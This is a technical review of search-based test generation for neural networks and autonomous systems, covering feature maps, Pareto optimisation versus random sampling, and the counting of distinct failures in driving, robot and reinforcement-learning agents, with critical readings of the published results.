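*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) applied MAP-Elites to two neural networks. One recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images. The other steers a simulated car from camera images, and learned to do so from the simulator's autopilot on 30 random roads at up to 15 miles per hour. The tool represents a digit as a set of curves and a road as a smooth line through control points, and creates new tests by moving the points.

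The researchers asked four people to choose the axes of the feature maps. Three looked at digits and all four looked at roads. They named the features that seemed to matter and rated each image on them. The researchers then looked for a formula that matched the ratings, and measured the match by correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

| Feature | Formula | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
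| Digit: boldness | Number of light pixels | 0.67 |
| Digit: discontinuity | Total distance between consecutive sections | 0.90 |
| Digit: rotation | Slope of a line fitted to the pixels | 0.43 |
| Digit: smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 0.05 |
| Road: smoothness | Radius of the tightest bend | 0.58 |
| Road: complexity | Number of turns | 0.63 |
| Road: orientation | Number of compass directions covered | 0.66 |

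This procedure makes the axes meaningful to people but limits which features can serve as axes. The researchers dropped smoothness for digits because no formula matched it, so failures caused by sharp angles would be scattered across the map with nothing to connect them. They kept rotation, although its formula explains only about 18% (0.43²) of the variation in the ratings. The roads all had the same asphalt, grass and clear weather, so even a full map would not show failures caused by fog.

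For roads, the researchers added two features of the drive, which were how much the steering angle varied and the car's average position in the lane. A road's score is the car's smallest distance to the lane's edge, as in the example above. A digit's score is the network's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any wrong one, so it is negative when the network is wrong.

### Filled and failing cells

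Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with two other tools. DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar inputs where one passes and the other fails. DLFuzz changes the pixels of an image to activate more of the network's neurons, so it can test only the digit classifier. Each run lasted one hour for digits, all of them fives, and ten hours for roads. The researchers repeated the digit runs 30 times and the road runs 10 times, and placed every tool's results on maps with two features and up to 25 intervals per feature.

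On digits, DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells for every pair of features. With boldness and rotation as axes, it found failures in over 250 more cells than the next best tool. On roads, it did best with the two features that describe the drive, filling 111.8 cells on average, of which 53.4 contained a failure. DeepJanus found failures in about five cells on the same map.

| Tool | Failing digits per run | Failing roads per run |
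|---|---|---|
| DeepHyperion, depending on the axes | 1,163 to 7,292 | 140 to 213 |
| DeepJanus | 43 | 5.2 |
| DLFuzz | 111 | not applicable |

The comparison of cells favours DeepHyperion because the other tools were not designed to cover these axes. The totals don't depend on the axes, but DeepJanus was built to find the border between passing and failing rather than to collect failures.

A map has at most 625 cells, so the 7,292 failing digits averaged at least 11.7 per cell, and the map keeps only one digit from each. One defect can also cause failures in several cells. If the steering network had learned too little about left-hand bends, for example, it would fail on roads with few turns and on roads with many, and fill cells all over the map. The researchers didn't repair the network, so the number of defects behind the 53 failing cells is unknown.

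### From cells to conditions

Zohdinasab and colleagues also calculated the share of inputs generated for each cell that made the system fail. They marked cells where this share was above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 65%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a cell where every input caused a failure needs at least eight inputs to be marked.

The digit maps contained several such regions. For example, thin fives that lean to the left were very likely to be misread. Because this describes the input, it could become a triggering condition. But the inputs in a cell are altered copies of inputs that the search kept because they failed or nearly failed, so the failure rate is probably higher than it would be for thin, left-leaning fives in general. Applying the same formulas to the real digits in MNIST would show how common such fives are and how often the network misreads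 them, but the paper reports no such check.

The lane-keeping maps were less useful for this purpose. With the number of turns and the tightest bend as axes, no region had a high failure rate. Clear regions appeared only when at least one axis described how the car drove. The researchers suggest that such features may better characterise the conditions that trigger a failure. But a description such as "the car steers back and forth close to the lane's edge" applies to a car that is already in trouble, so an engineer couldn't use it to decide which roads to avoid.

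Some apparent failures in extreme cells may not be real failures. The maps include bold fives in which part of the stroke closes into a circle, and the network classifies them as a six or a nine. If people would read them the same way, the test's expected label is wrong and the network is right. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) checked how often this kind of problem occurs, using five test generators, three classification tasks, two automatic validators and 220 human assessors. The automatic validators accepted 84% of the generated inputs, but even valid inputs did not always keep their expected label.

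DeepHyperion checks its inputs. The control points of a digit must stay inside the image. A road must fit inside a fixed square, must not cross itself and must not end where it starts. These rules exclude malformed inputs, but they don't ensure that a five is still a five or that every bend is physically possible to drive.

### Scoring lane departures in a competition

The organisers of the 2023 testing competition at the SBFT workshop on search-based and fuzz testing used feature maps to compare tools from different teams. Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, report that six tools generated roads for two driving agents. BeamNG.AI, which comes with the simulator, knows the whole road in advance. The other agent uses DAVE-2, the network design that DeepHyperion tested. Each run lasted three hours. A drive counted as a failure if more than 85% of the car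 left the lane for BeamNG.AI, which drove at up to 70 km/h, or more than 10% for DAVE-2, which drove at up to 25 km/h.

The organisers scored diversity on a map with four axes: the directions covered by the road, its sharpest curvature, the variation in steering and the position in the lane. They divided each axis into ten intervals, which gives 10,000 cells. Since only a short stretch of road causes a departure, they measured the features from 30 metres before the departure to 30 metres after, whereas DeepHyperion had measured the whole road. They also rejected roads with overly sharp turns.

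A tool's score for one run is the number of cells in which it caused a failure, divided by the number of cells in which any tool did so in any run on that agent. Its final score is the sum of its average scores on the two agents. The table below switches the two published coverage columns, which were probably printed in the wrong order. As published, they give the tool WOGAN ten times as much coverage on the agent where it caused 0.4 failures per run as on the one where it caused 22.8.

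| Tool | Failures, BeamNG.AI | Coverage | Failures, DAVE-2 | Coverage | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 43.3 | 0.138 | 6.0 | 0.085 | 0.222 |
| RIGAA | 30.3 | 0.091 | 4.2 | 0.059 | 0.151 |
| WOGAN | 22.8 | 0.064 | 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.070 |
| EvoMBT | 13.5 | 0.043 | 1.4 | 0.020 | 0.062 |
| RoadSign | 1.8 | 0.006 | 2.4 | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| Spirale | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

Coverage is almost proportional to the number of failures. Each failure added about 0.003 to coverage on BeamNG.AI and about 0.014 on DAVE-2, whichever tool found it, and counting failures would have ranked the tools in the same order on each agent. Biagiola and colleagues take the similar trends as a sign that the failures were quite diverse. The trends could equally mean that the cells are too small. With 10,000 cells and at most a few dozen failures per run, two nearly identical departures can easily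 fall into neighbouring cells and count as different. Scoring the same failures on a coarser grid would help to show which explanation is right.

The score also depends on which tools are compared. The denominator excludes any kind of failure that no tool found, and adding a tool that finds many new cells would lower the other tools' scores.

Some tools do well without a feature map. In *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study*, Moghadam, Borg and colleagues (2022) tested BeamNG.AI with Deeper, which scores tests by how far the car strays from the centre of the lane. Under lenient conditions, one version of Deeper triggered considerably more failures than the tools in the 2021 competition. These failures were about as varied as those from the competing tool that had found the most.

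### Clusters that guide the search

BehAVExplor, a tool by Cheng and colleagues, describes drives without needing people to choose feature-map axes. It summarises the car's motion in each one-second window with eight statistics, such as the mean and variance of the speed, and sorts all windows into ten numbered clusters. A drive then becomes a string of cluster numbers, such as 1-1-2-3-3-3.

To compare two drives, the program counts the positions at which their strings differ, adds the difference in length and divides by the longer length. The strings 1-1-2-3-3-3 and 1-1-2-2 differ at one of their four shared positions and by two in length, so their distance is (1 + 2)/6 = 0.5. A distance above 0.4 counts as new behaviour. Because the comparison goes position by position, a drive in which the car does the same things a few seconds later can also count as new.

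The search builds new scenarios from earlier ones. It keeps a scenario as a starting point if the behaviour is new or if the car came closer to breaking a requirement than it did in the parent scenario. It records failing scenarios but does not build on them, which removes one source of duplicates. If a starting point has led to many violations, the search makes small changes to the speeds and positions of the other cars. If it has been unproductive, the search gives those cars entirely new routes.

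Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in four traffic scenes. They counted a violation when the car collided, touched a line it must not cross, or failed to reach its destination, and they sorted the violations into kinds by hand. Across five 12-hour runs per scene, BehAVExplor found 16 kinds, including all those found by the evolutionary tool AVFuzzer (12), random testing (10) and SAMOTA (8), which pursues several objectives at once.

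They also ran the tool without the clusters, so that only closeness to a violation guided it. The table gives violations per run, followed by the number of kinds.

| Scene | Random testing | Without clusters | With clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across a junction | 37.8 / 6.2 | 68.8 / 6.0 | 63.6 / 9.4 |
| Left turn at a junction | 34.4 / 4.8 | 87.8 / 4.6 | 78.0 / 8.0 |
| Following a lane | 15.6 / 4.4 | 58.8 / 4.0 | 50.2 / 5.6 |
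| Changing lanes | 38.6 / 4.8 | 66.0 / 3.4 | 51.6 / 5.6 |

(The paper prints 61.6 as the last total, but its parts add up to 51.6.)

Without clusters, the search found about two to four times as many violations as random testing but slightly fewer kinds of violation in every scene. With clusters, it found fewer violations but more kinds. This is better evidence for a diversity objective than the competition scores, because people judged the kinds separately from the measure that guided the search. However, the judges were the tool's developers, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed.

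Some of the 16 kinds come close to triggering conditions. For example, Apollo treats a slow vehicle as stationary and then collides with it, and it doesn't account for a turning bus swinging into the next lane. Others, such as "aggressive overtaking", only describe what the car did. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how often a collision follows when another vehicle is slow, and they didn't repair any of the failures. They also fed Apollo the true positions of all objects to avoid delays in the simulated sensors, so none of the 16 kinds could come from a camera that missed something.

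### Terrain for walking robots

*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park, 2025) uses the kind of failure as the axes of its feature map. Quality-diversity is the general name for methods like MAP-Elites. The search shapes the ground under two simulated robots, the two-legged Cassie and the four-legged ANYmal, by adjusting 64 parameters that define eight overlapping bumps and hollows.

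As Cassie walks, the program adds up five penalties: for turning wrongly, moving forwards at the wrong speed, moving sideways at the wrong speed, stepping too hard and stumbling. Each penalty's share of the total is one axis, and a sixth axis records whether the robot's pelvis hit the ground. Two terrains therefore fall in different cells if the robot struggles on them in different ways, even if they look alike.

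Walking is sensitive to small changes at the start, so the program runs each terrain 20 times and lowers the score if the results vary. It found 930 terrains for Cassie in about eight hours. Only about 3,500 of the grid's 200,000 cells can realistically be filled, because the five shares must add up to one. One terrain revealed that Cassie always turns to one side on a narrow platform, but only at a particular width. The researchers note that hand-made tests might have missed this.

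They then used the terrains to train the robots further. For comparison, they trained some copies for the same length of time on hand-made terrains alone, and others on a mixture of hand-made and difficult random terrains. The table gives the success rates on terrains that the robots hadn't trained on.

| Robot and test terrain | Hand-made training | Random terrains added | Generated terrains added |
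|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie, generated | 74.3% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| Cassie, difficult random | 92.8% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| ANYmal, generated | 59.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% |
| ANYmal, difficult random | 86.5% | 95.4% | 97.6% |

On random test terrains, training on generated terrains helped only slightly more than training on random ones. These results matter most, because the generated test terrains come from the same map as the generated training terrains and may resemble them. Success means only that the robot's body didn't hit anything, so a robot that gets stuck in front of an obstacle also succeeds. The search doesn't guarantee that a terrain can be crossed, and Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues acknowledge that some are unrealistic. They report success over all terrains together, so it's unclear which kinds of failure the training removed.

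## Covering the whole failure region of automated driving systems

A feature map spreads failures over axes that people chose beforehand. Many tools for testing driving systems instead score each simulated scene on several measures at once, such as how close the car came to a pedestrian and how fast it was moving, and search for the worst combinations. This method, Pareto optimisation, finds failures quickly, but it is much less clear that it finds the whole failure region, the set of all inputs that make the system fail. In one comparison, plain random sampling covered that region better.

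### What NSGA-II keeps

One scene dominates another if it is at least as dangerous on every measure and more dangerous on at least one. The scenes that no other scene dominates are Pareto-optimal. Their inputs form the Pareto set, and their scores form the Pareto front. Pareto optimisation does not combine the measures into a single score, so the tester does not have to decide in advance how to weigh speed against closeness.

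The most prominent algorithm of this kind, according to *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024), is NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm. It produces each new generation in four steps:

1. It mutates and recombines the current scenes, runs the offspring and pools them with their parents.
2. It sorts the pool into fronts. Front 1 contains the scenes that nothing in the pool dominates. Front 2 contains the scenes that only members of front 1 dominate, and so on.
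3. It fills the next population from front 1, then front 2, until it reaches a front that is too large for the remaining places.
4. From that front, it takes the scenes with the largest crowding distance.

Crowding distance describes how isolated a scene's scores are. For each measure, NSGA-II sorts the scenes of a front by score, takes the difference between the scores of a scene's two neighbours and divides it by the range of scores in the front. The crowding distance is the sum of these values over all measures. A scene with the highest or lowest score on any measure gets an infinite distance, so NSGA-II keeps it before the others in its front.

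Suppose a car is parking itself at 2.8 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. The car's closeness to the pedestrian ranges from 0 (far away) to 1 (contact), and the car fails if it is moving faster than 1 metre per second while closeness exceeds 0.7. The scores below are invented.

| Scene | Pedestrian's speed | Pedestrian sets off after | Closeness | Car's speed at that moment |
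|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.98 | 2.4 m/s |
| B | 0.6 m/s | 0.6 s | 0.96 | 2.6 m/s |
| C | 1.9 m/s | 4.0 s | 0.95 | 2.3 m/s |

All three scenes are clear failures. A and B are almost the same, with a slow pedestrian setting off early. In C, a fast pedestrian sets off late, and the failure could well have a different cause. But C scores slightly lower than A and B on both measures, so both dominate it. If the population has room for two scenes, NSGA-II drops C and builds the next generation from two near-copies.

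Crowding distance doesn't help C, because NSGA-II only uses it to choose between scenes in the same front. Even if C had scored 0.97 and 2.5 and so belonged to front 1, A and B would have the extreme scores and get infinite distances, while C would lie between them with a distance of 2. NSGA-II would still drop C, although it is the only scene with different inputs.

More generally, *Mapping the Fitness Landscape* (2026) warns that NSGA-II and similar algorithms can collapse to a few regions of inputs even when the front looks well covered. Some later algorithms measure crowding over inputs as well as scores, and *Niching Diversity Estimation for Multi-modal Multi-objective Optimization* (2021) names Omni-optimizer as one of the first. Measuring crowding this way would keep C when it shares a front with A and B, but not when they dominate it.

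### A curve cannot fill an area

In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue that no algorithm of this type can be expected to cover the failure region. They assume that the search optimises several numerical scores by Pareto dominance, and that the failing scores fill a region with as many dimensions as there are scores. The parking example meets both assumptions, since "closeness above 0.7 and speed above 1" marks out an area in the plane of the two scores.

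The Pareto front for two scores is at most a curve, so it can't fill an area. Similarly, with three inputs, the failing scenes fill a volume, but the Pareto set is at most a surface within it, provided that every input affects the scores. If the pedestrian's speed made no difference, for example, every speed would be equally optimal. A search that converges on the Pareto set therefore misses most of the failure region.

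The argument holds for any number of scores and any algorithm that aims for the Pareto set. However, it is more convincing about where a search ends up than about how much the search misses. A curve can pass close to every point of a narrow region, and the tester can also keep failures found on the way to the front. In practice, the important quantity is how far the remaining failures lie from those already found.

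### Distance to the nearest failure found

Sorokin and colleagues measure this with the Coverage Inverted Distance (CID). They first run the system on an even grid of inputs and keep those that fail as a reference set, Z. If A is the set of failures that a search has found, then

CID(A, Z) = (1/|Z|) · Σ d(z, A), summed over all z in Z

where d(z, A) is the distance from the reference failure z to the nearest member of A. A CID of zero means that the search found every reference failure, and lower values are better.

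In the two-mode example, the system fails above 2 (mode A) and below −3 (mode B). On a grid from −4 to 4 in steps of 0.5, the failing points are −4, −3.5, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. A search that finds all four points in mode A but none in mode B has a CID of (6.5 + 6)/6 = 2.08. A search that finds only −3.5 and 3, one in each mode, has a better (lower) CID of 0.42.

Extra failures can only lower the CID, so it doesn't penalise a search for finding many. But it counts every point of the reference set equally, however severe the accident or likely the scene. It also needs many simulation runs. A grid with 25 values for each of three inputs takes 15,625, and one with ten inputs would take about 95 trillion. Sorokin and colleagues therefore propose the CID only for comparing algorithms on small problems.

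### Random sampling against Pareto search

They compared the algorithms on two systems. One is an industrial valet-parking system that detects objects with lidar. They tested it on a scene like the one above, and the search could vary the car's maximum speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian sets off. The other is a classifier for handwritten digits, tested on altered versions of 20 images of the digit 5. For each system, they used three increasingly strict definitions of failure.

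Besides NSGA-II, they tested OMOPSO, which moves a swarm of candidates through the input space towards the best positions found so far. They also tested a version of NSGA-II with two additions modelled on DeepJanus. A diversity objective rewards novel inputs, as in novelty search, and repopulation replaces the most dominated candidates in each generation with random new ones. Every method had 2,000 runs for parking and 1,000 for digits, and they repeated each experiment ten times. They counted failures from all generations, not just the final front, which favours Pareto search.

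The table gives the average CID for the parking system. The percentages are the shares of grid points that fail.

| Definition of failure | Random sampling | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with diversity | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (3.6%) | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Medium (0.6%) | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strict (0.4%) | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random sampling had the best average in every row. Its advantage over plain NSGA-II was statistically significant for the loose and medium definitions but not for the strict one (p = 0.08). On the digits, it was significantly better than every other method under all three definitions.

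Pareto search was still much better at finding individual failures. In one run with the loose definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random sampling found 89, though NSGA-II's were bunched together and the random ones were spread throughout the region. With the strict definition, the counts were 111 and 10. On average, NSGA-II found its first failure after 1.5 iterations under the loose definition and 3.4 under the strict one, compared with 5 and 10 for random sampling.

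In the example, a diversity objective would give C a high score on a third measure, so A and B would no longer dominate it. Averaged over the three definitions, the two additions closed about 61% of the gap between NSGA-II and random sampling on the parking system and 44% on the digits. But the extended version never beat random sampling and was significantly worse in four of the six comparisons. The researchers didn't test the additions separately, and repopulation may account for much of the improvement because it is itself a form of random sampling.

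The result depends on failures being fairly common. Even with the strict definition, 2,000 random runs should contain about eight failures. In the lunar lander simulation, only about one run in two million failed, so 2,000 random runs would almost certainly have found none. The measure also suits random sampling, which draws its inputs evenly from the same space that the reference grid covers evenly. The researchers don't mention rescaling the inputs. If they didn't rescale them, the pedestrian's starting time, which ranges over five seconds, would count for more in the measure than either speed.

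Other comparisons have had mixed results. Sorokin and colleagues cite work by Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol in which random tests of a lane-keeping system were more diverse than those from NSGA-II, and work by Ebadi and colleagues in which a genetic algorithm produced more diverse tests than random search. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) found that a diversified search matched random sampling's average failure coverage of 78% over five systems and found substantially more failures. Failure coverage is the share of known failure clusters that a method reaches, so it is coarser than CID. *SimFusion* (2026), a method that combines driving simulations that need little compute with detailed ones, reached an average coverage of 94%. Its average entropy was only 0.45, though, so its failures were concentrated in some of the clusters.

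Sorokin and colleagues did not study what causes the failures. They hope that failures from across the whole region will make the causes easier to find later, but their experiment doesn't test this.

### Learning where the failures end

Random sampling wastes most of its runs on scenes that pass. A model that predicts where failures lie could confine the sampling to that part of the input space. Sorokin and Kerscher (2024), in *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines*, combine such a model with NSGA-II. Their algorithm alternates between two phases:

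1. NSGA-II searches for several generations, starting from the best scenes so far, with failing scenes ranked ahead of passing ones.
2. A support vector machine learns to separate all the failing scenes from all the passing ones. The program then draws 30 new scenes from the region that the model predicts will fail, runs them and adds the results to the pool.

A support vector machine separates two groups with a boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. The boundary can be curved if the machine uses a kernel function, which in effect compares each new scene with known examples. An earlier method, NSGA-II-DT, used decision trees, which split on one input at a time and so enclose the failures in boxes. The corners of these boxes often contain passing or untested scenes. NSGA-II-DT also restarts its search from failures it has already found, whereas the newer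 algorithm draws new scenes from across the predicted failure region.

On a similar valet-parking task, with at least 1,000 runs per method and ten repetitions, the support vector version found 93 distinct failures on average, compared with 69 for the decision-tree version and 28 for random sampling. To count distinct failures, Sorokin and Kerscher divided the failing range of closeness and speed scores into a grid with 50 intervals per axis and counted the occupied cells. Scenes A and C would count as one failure if their scores fell in the same cell, while A and B might count as two. The experiment therefore doesn't show better coverage of the inputs, and the researchers didn't report a CID.

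The model can only enclose failures the search has already reached. If every known failure in the two-mode example lies above 2, the predicted region will lie there too, and the new samples will never reach mode B. Curved boundaries are also harder to use as triggering conditions. A decision tree might yield a rule such as "the pedestrian walks faster than 1.5 metres per second and sets off after 3 seconds", which an engineer can check against traffic data. A boundary defined by similarity to stored examples may fit the failures better, but it gives no such rule.

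### Seeds far apart and road users that repel

Dense traffic has far too many inputs for a reference grid. On one map in the CARLA simulator, a car and five others can start in about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ arrangements. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents PtoP, a tool that chooses varied and dangerous starting scenes for such traffic. Other programs then steer the surrounding road users during the simulation.

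PtoP begins with adaptive random seeding. It draws a set of random scenes and picks the one farthest from its nearest neighbour among the scenes already run. For example, if it has run scenes at 0 and 10 on a single scale and draws candidates at 1, 6 and 9, it picks 6, which is 4 away from the nearest earlier scene, while the other two are each 1 away.

Next, it adjusts the chosen scene with a method called Stein variational gradient descent. The road users that look most dangerous become particles. A particle's position consists of the road user's distance from the car along and across the road and the difference in their headings. A small neural network, trained during testing on collisions and near misses, predicts the hazard at each position. Particle i then moves in the direction

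φ(x_i) = (1/N) · Σ [ k(x_j, x_i) · τ · g_j + β · ∇k(x_j, x_i) ], summed over j = 1 to N

Here g_j is the slope of the predicted hazard at particle j, and k measures how similar two particles' positions are, falling from 1 when they are identical towards 0 when they are far apart. The g term moves particles towards higher predicted hazard, while the ∇k term, the slope of k with respect to x_j, pushes them apart. The weights τ and β set the strength of the two effects.

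Suppose two particles lie at 0 and 1 on a line, both with weight 1, and the hazard rises to the right with a slope of 1. If similarity is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between two particles, theirs is 0.37. The formula moves the left particle 0.32 to the right and the right one 1.05 to the right, each multiplied by the step size, so both move towards higher hazard and the gap between them widens. On a flat peak, where the slope is zero, only the repulsion between the particles would move them.

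The repulsion acts only between road users in the same scene. It keeps five cars and cyclists from starting in the same dangerous spot, and another rule keeps them at least a lane's width apart. So variety between scenes has to come mainly from the seeding.

Liang and colleagues tested Apollo on four maps with 20 other road users, using 400 runs per map and four repetitions. They counted a violation when the car collided, crossed a solid line, ran a red light or stood still for more than 15 seconds despite a free path. The table shows averages over the four maps, calculated from the published results. All four versions use the same program to steer the other road users. Distance is the average difference between the starting scenes of two violations. Map coverage is the share of the map's starting points that road users near the car occupied in at least one violation.

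| Choice of starting scenes | Runs with a violation | Distance | Map coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive seeding and particles (PtoP) | 22.8% | 0.32 | 49% |
| Random seeding and particles | 19.7% | 0.30 | 46% |
| Genetic algorithm | 20.2% | 0.29 | 39% |
| Random seeding alone | 19.9% | 0.29 | 43% |

Without adaptive seeding, the distance falls almost to the level of random scenes, but most of the map coverage remains. Liang and colleagues conclude that the seeding finds further failure modes and the particles explore within each one. They use "failure mode" to mean a separate region of dangerous starting conditions and make no claim about causes. They didn't count these regions.

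The figures fit this explanation but don't establish it. Average distance is a poor guide to the number of modes. On a scale from 0 to 1, failures split equally between the two ends are 0.5 apart on average, while failures spread evenly along it are only 0.33 apart, so two tight clusters would score better than full coverage. Particles without adaptive seeding produced no more violations than random scenes and added only about three percentage points of map coverage. The researchers didn't test adaptive seeding without particles, so the seeding alone might account for most of the gain.

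Liang and colleagues also analysed six cases by hand. In one, a driver behind a cyclist speeds up, the cyclist moves over into Apollo's lane to make way, and Apollo is too close to stop. Traffic observers could recognise and count situations like this. But Liang and colleagues didn't vary the situation to see when Apollo handles it safely, or check whether a careful driver could have avoided the cyclist. They didn't repair any of the failures.

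### When Pareto search beats random sampling

Pareto search beat random sampling in *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), a study of corrupted images, text and programming tasks. *TESTNAV* combined four kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur for images, at six levels each, which gives 1,296 combinations. It scored each combination on how much it reduced a model's performance and how closely the corrupted inputs still resembled the originals. The aim was to find every Pareto-optimal combination, meaning one where no other does more damage without losing resemblance.

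Evaluating all 1,296 combinations gave the right answer, a set of 12 to 30 combinations depending on the dataset and the measure of resemblance. The share of this set that NSGA-II had found was then recorded after each new combination it tried. Averaged over the whole search, this share was between 0.65 and 0.73 for NSGA-II and between 0.49 and 0.53 for random sampling. NSGA-II was ahead in all eight comparisons.

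This result is compatible with the parking study because the two searches had different targets. Arif and colleagues didn't need combinations that score slightly worse than another on both measures, so their search could drop them without loss. Sorokin and colleagues wanted to find every failing scene, so C counts as much as A. NSGA-II moved quickly towards the extreme scores in both studies, but only the parking study counted the failures it missed.

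A tester who wants the most damaging corruptions at each level of realism should therefore use a search that looks for the front, though not necessarily NSGA-II. In five of the eight comparisons, a simpler search that used only the lower of the two scores did better than NSGA-II. Arif and colleagues suggest that NSGA-II helps when the front is broad, but one of the simpler searches won even on the broadest front, which had 30 combinations.

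The Pareto front is a less suitable target for finding distinct failures, because it changes with the choice of scores. Arif and colleagues measured image resemblance in two ways, by comparing each image with its original and by comparing the two whole collections. Both measures gave 27 optimal combinations of corruptions, but 21 of them involved only one or two kinds of corruption under the first measure, compared with 11 under the second.

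## Counting the distinct failures of reinforcement-learning agents

Sorokin and colleagues' parking test had only three inputs, so they could check how much of the failure region a search had missed. Their measure, the Coverage Inverted Distance, needs a grid of reference failures, and nobody can build one for a robot whose starting posture takes 47 numbers to describe. Researchers who test such systems usually cluster the failures after the search and count the clusters. The count depends on choices that can change which tool looks better.

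Much of this work uses the same three systems under test, all of them reinforcement-learning agents. (In adaptive stress testing, the learning agent was the tester.) Each learned its task by trial and error in a simulator:

- The parking agent must reach a given space without hitting parked cars. A test sets 24 values: the goal, the car's position and heading, and which of 20 spaces are occupied.
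- The humanoid agent must keep a two-legged robot from falling. A test sets the starting positions and velocities of its joints.
- The driving agent steers a small car by camera in the DonkeyCar simulator and must stay on the track. A test sets 12 pieces of road.

The training log records every practice run and whether the agent failed. For the parking agent, it holds 5,099 runs with 132 failures.

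### Searching for likely and varied failures

INDAGO, an earlier tool by Biagiola and Tonella, uses this log to save simulation time. It trains a small neural network, called a surrogate model, to predict how likely the agent is to fail from the test settings alone. A genetic algorithm then searches for settings with a high predicted probability of failure, with no reward for variety, and INDAGO simulates only the final candidates.

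Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, added a second objective. Their tool, INDAGO-Nexus, works as follows:

1. It starts from settings on which the agent failed during training.
2. It evolves a population of 50 candidates for up to 50 generations. Each candidate has two scores, its predicted probability of failure and its distance from the tests already in an archive.
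3. When the Pareto front stops improving, the tool adds one candidate from the front to the archive and starts again.
4. It runs the archived tests in the simulator to see which of them really fail.

Bartlett and colleagues tried two ways of measuring the distance. The first is the average Euclidean distance to all archived tests, which, like the path bonus at the crosswalk, still rewards an exact copy of a rare test. The second uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce many numbers to a few combinations that keep most of the variation, then takes the distance to the centre of the nearest cluster. With this measure, a copy of a rare test scores badly if that test has its own cluster.

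They also compared two evolutionary algorithms, NSGA-II and AGE-MOEA, which replaces NSGA-II's crowding distance with a score that adapts to the front. For step 3, they compared choosing the candidate most likely to fail with choosing the "knee point", the best compromise between the two scores. They ran each of the eight resulting versions 50 times per agent.

### From traces to a number of clusters

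To count unique failures, Bartlett and colleagues compared what the agent did in each failing run. They recorded position over time for the two vehicles and vertical movement for the humanoid. They compressed these traces with PCA and grouped them with k-means, which places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Each cluster that contains a failure counts as one unique failure.

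The user of k-means has to choose k, the number of clusters. Bartlett and colleagues chose it using the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. They raised k only if this score improved by at least 20%, so that noise would not create extra clusters.

PCA and k-means need traces of equal length, so the shorter ones were padded with zeros, which can distort the comparison. Suppose a car's positions along a line are 10, 11, 12 and 13 before it crashes. A second car takes the same route but crashes one step earlier, so its padded trace is 10, 11, 12, 0. A third car drives differently, and its trace is 10, 12, 14, 15. The Euclidean distance from the first trace is 13 to the second but only 3 to the third. Clustering may therefore separate early crashes from late ones, even when the agent made the same mistake in both.

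The table compares INDAGO with the version of INDAGO-Nexus that uses AGE-MOEA, Euclidean distance and the knee point. The values are medians over 50 runs, and an entropy of 1 again means a perfectly even spread.

| Agent and tool | Unique failures | Entropy of traces | Entropy of test settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, INDAGO-Nexus | 7 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Parking, INDAGO | 5 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Humanoid, INDAGO-Nexus | 1 | 0 | 0 |
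| Humanoid, INDAGO | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Driving, INDAGO-Nexus | 5.5 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Driving, INDAGO | 3 | 0.34 | 0.62 |

On parking, INDAGO found more failures in total (14.5 against 10) but fewer unique ones. BehAVExplor's tests of Apollo showed the same trade-off. On the humanoid, the tools found only one or two failures per run, too few to show any difference in variety.

The driving result is less certain than the 83% improvement suggests. INDAGO-Nexus's median count was 5.5, with an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the runs) of 6. Counts would vary this much if the silhouette rule chose few clusters in some runs and many in others, but Bartlett and colleagues don't report how many it chose.

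They conclude that the knee point gives more varied failures across all scenarios. Their results support this on parking, where the knee point led to 7 unique failures and the likeliest candidate led to 3 or 4, but not on the driving agent, where the knee point led to 5 or 5.5 and the likeliest candidate led to 6. The choice between NSGA-II and AGE-MOEA hardly mattered on the driving agent, since their medians never differed by more than half a failure.

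INDAGO-Nexus also reached its first failure sooner, by 18% on parking and 67% on driving. But the team ran some of the driving tests on a different computer, which was considerably faster despite its weaker hardware, so the difference in machines may explain part of the 67%.

### Replays of known failures

Both tools start their search from failures in the training log, so they can return a failure that is already known. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, counting a failure as novel only if its settings, rounded to four decimal places, differ from those of every failure in the log.

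They also found that the log is partly out of date, because the agent kept learning after each entry. When they repeated 5,162 of the logged drives with the finished driving agent, the outcome changed in 518. Of these, 227 changed from failing to passing and 291 from passing to failing, so chance probably plays a part as well. On parking, the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%.

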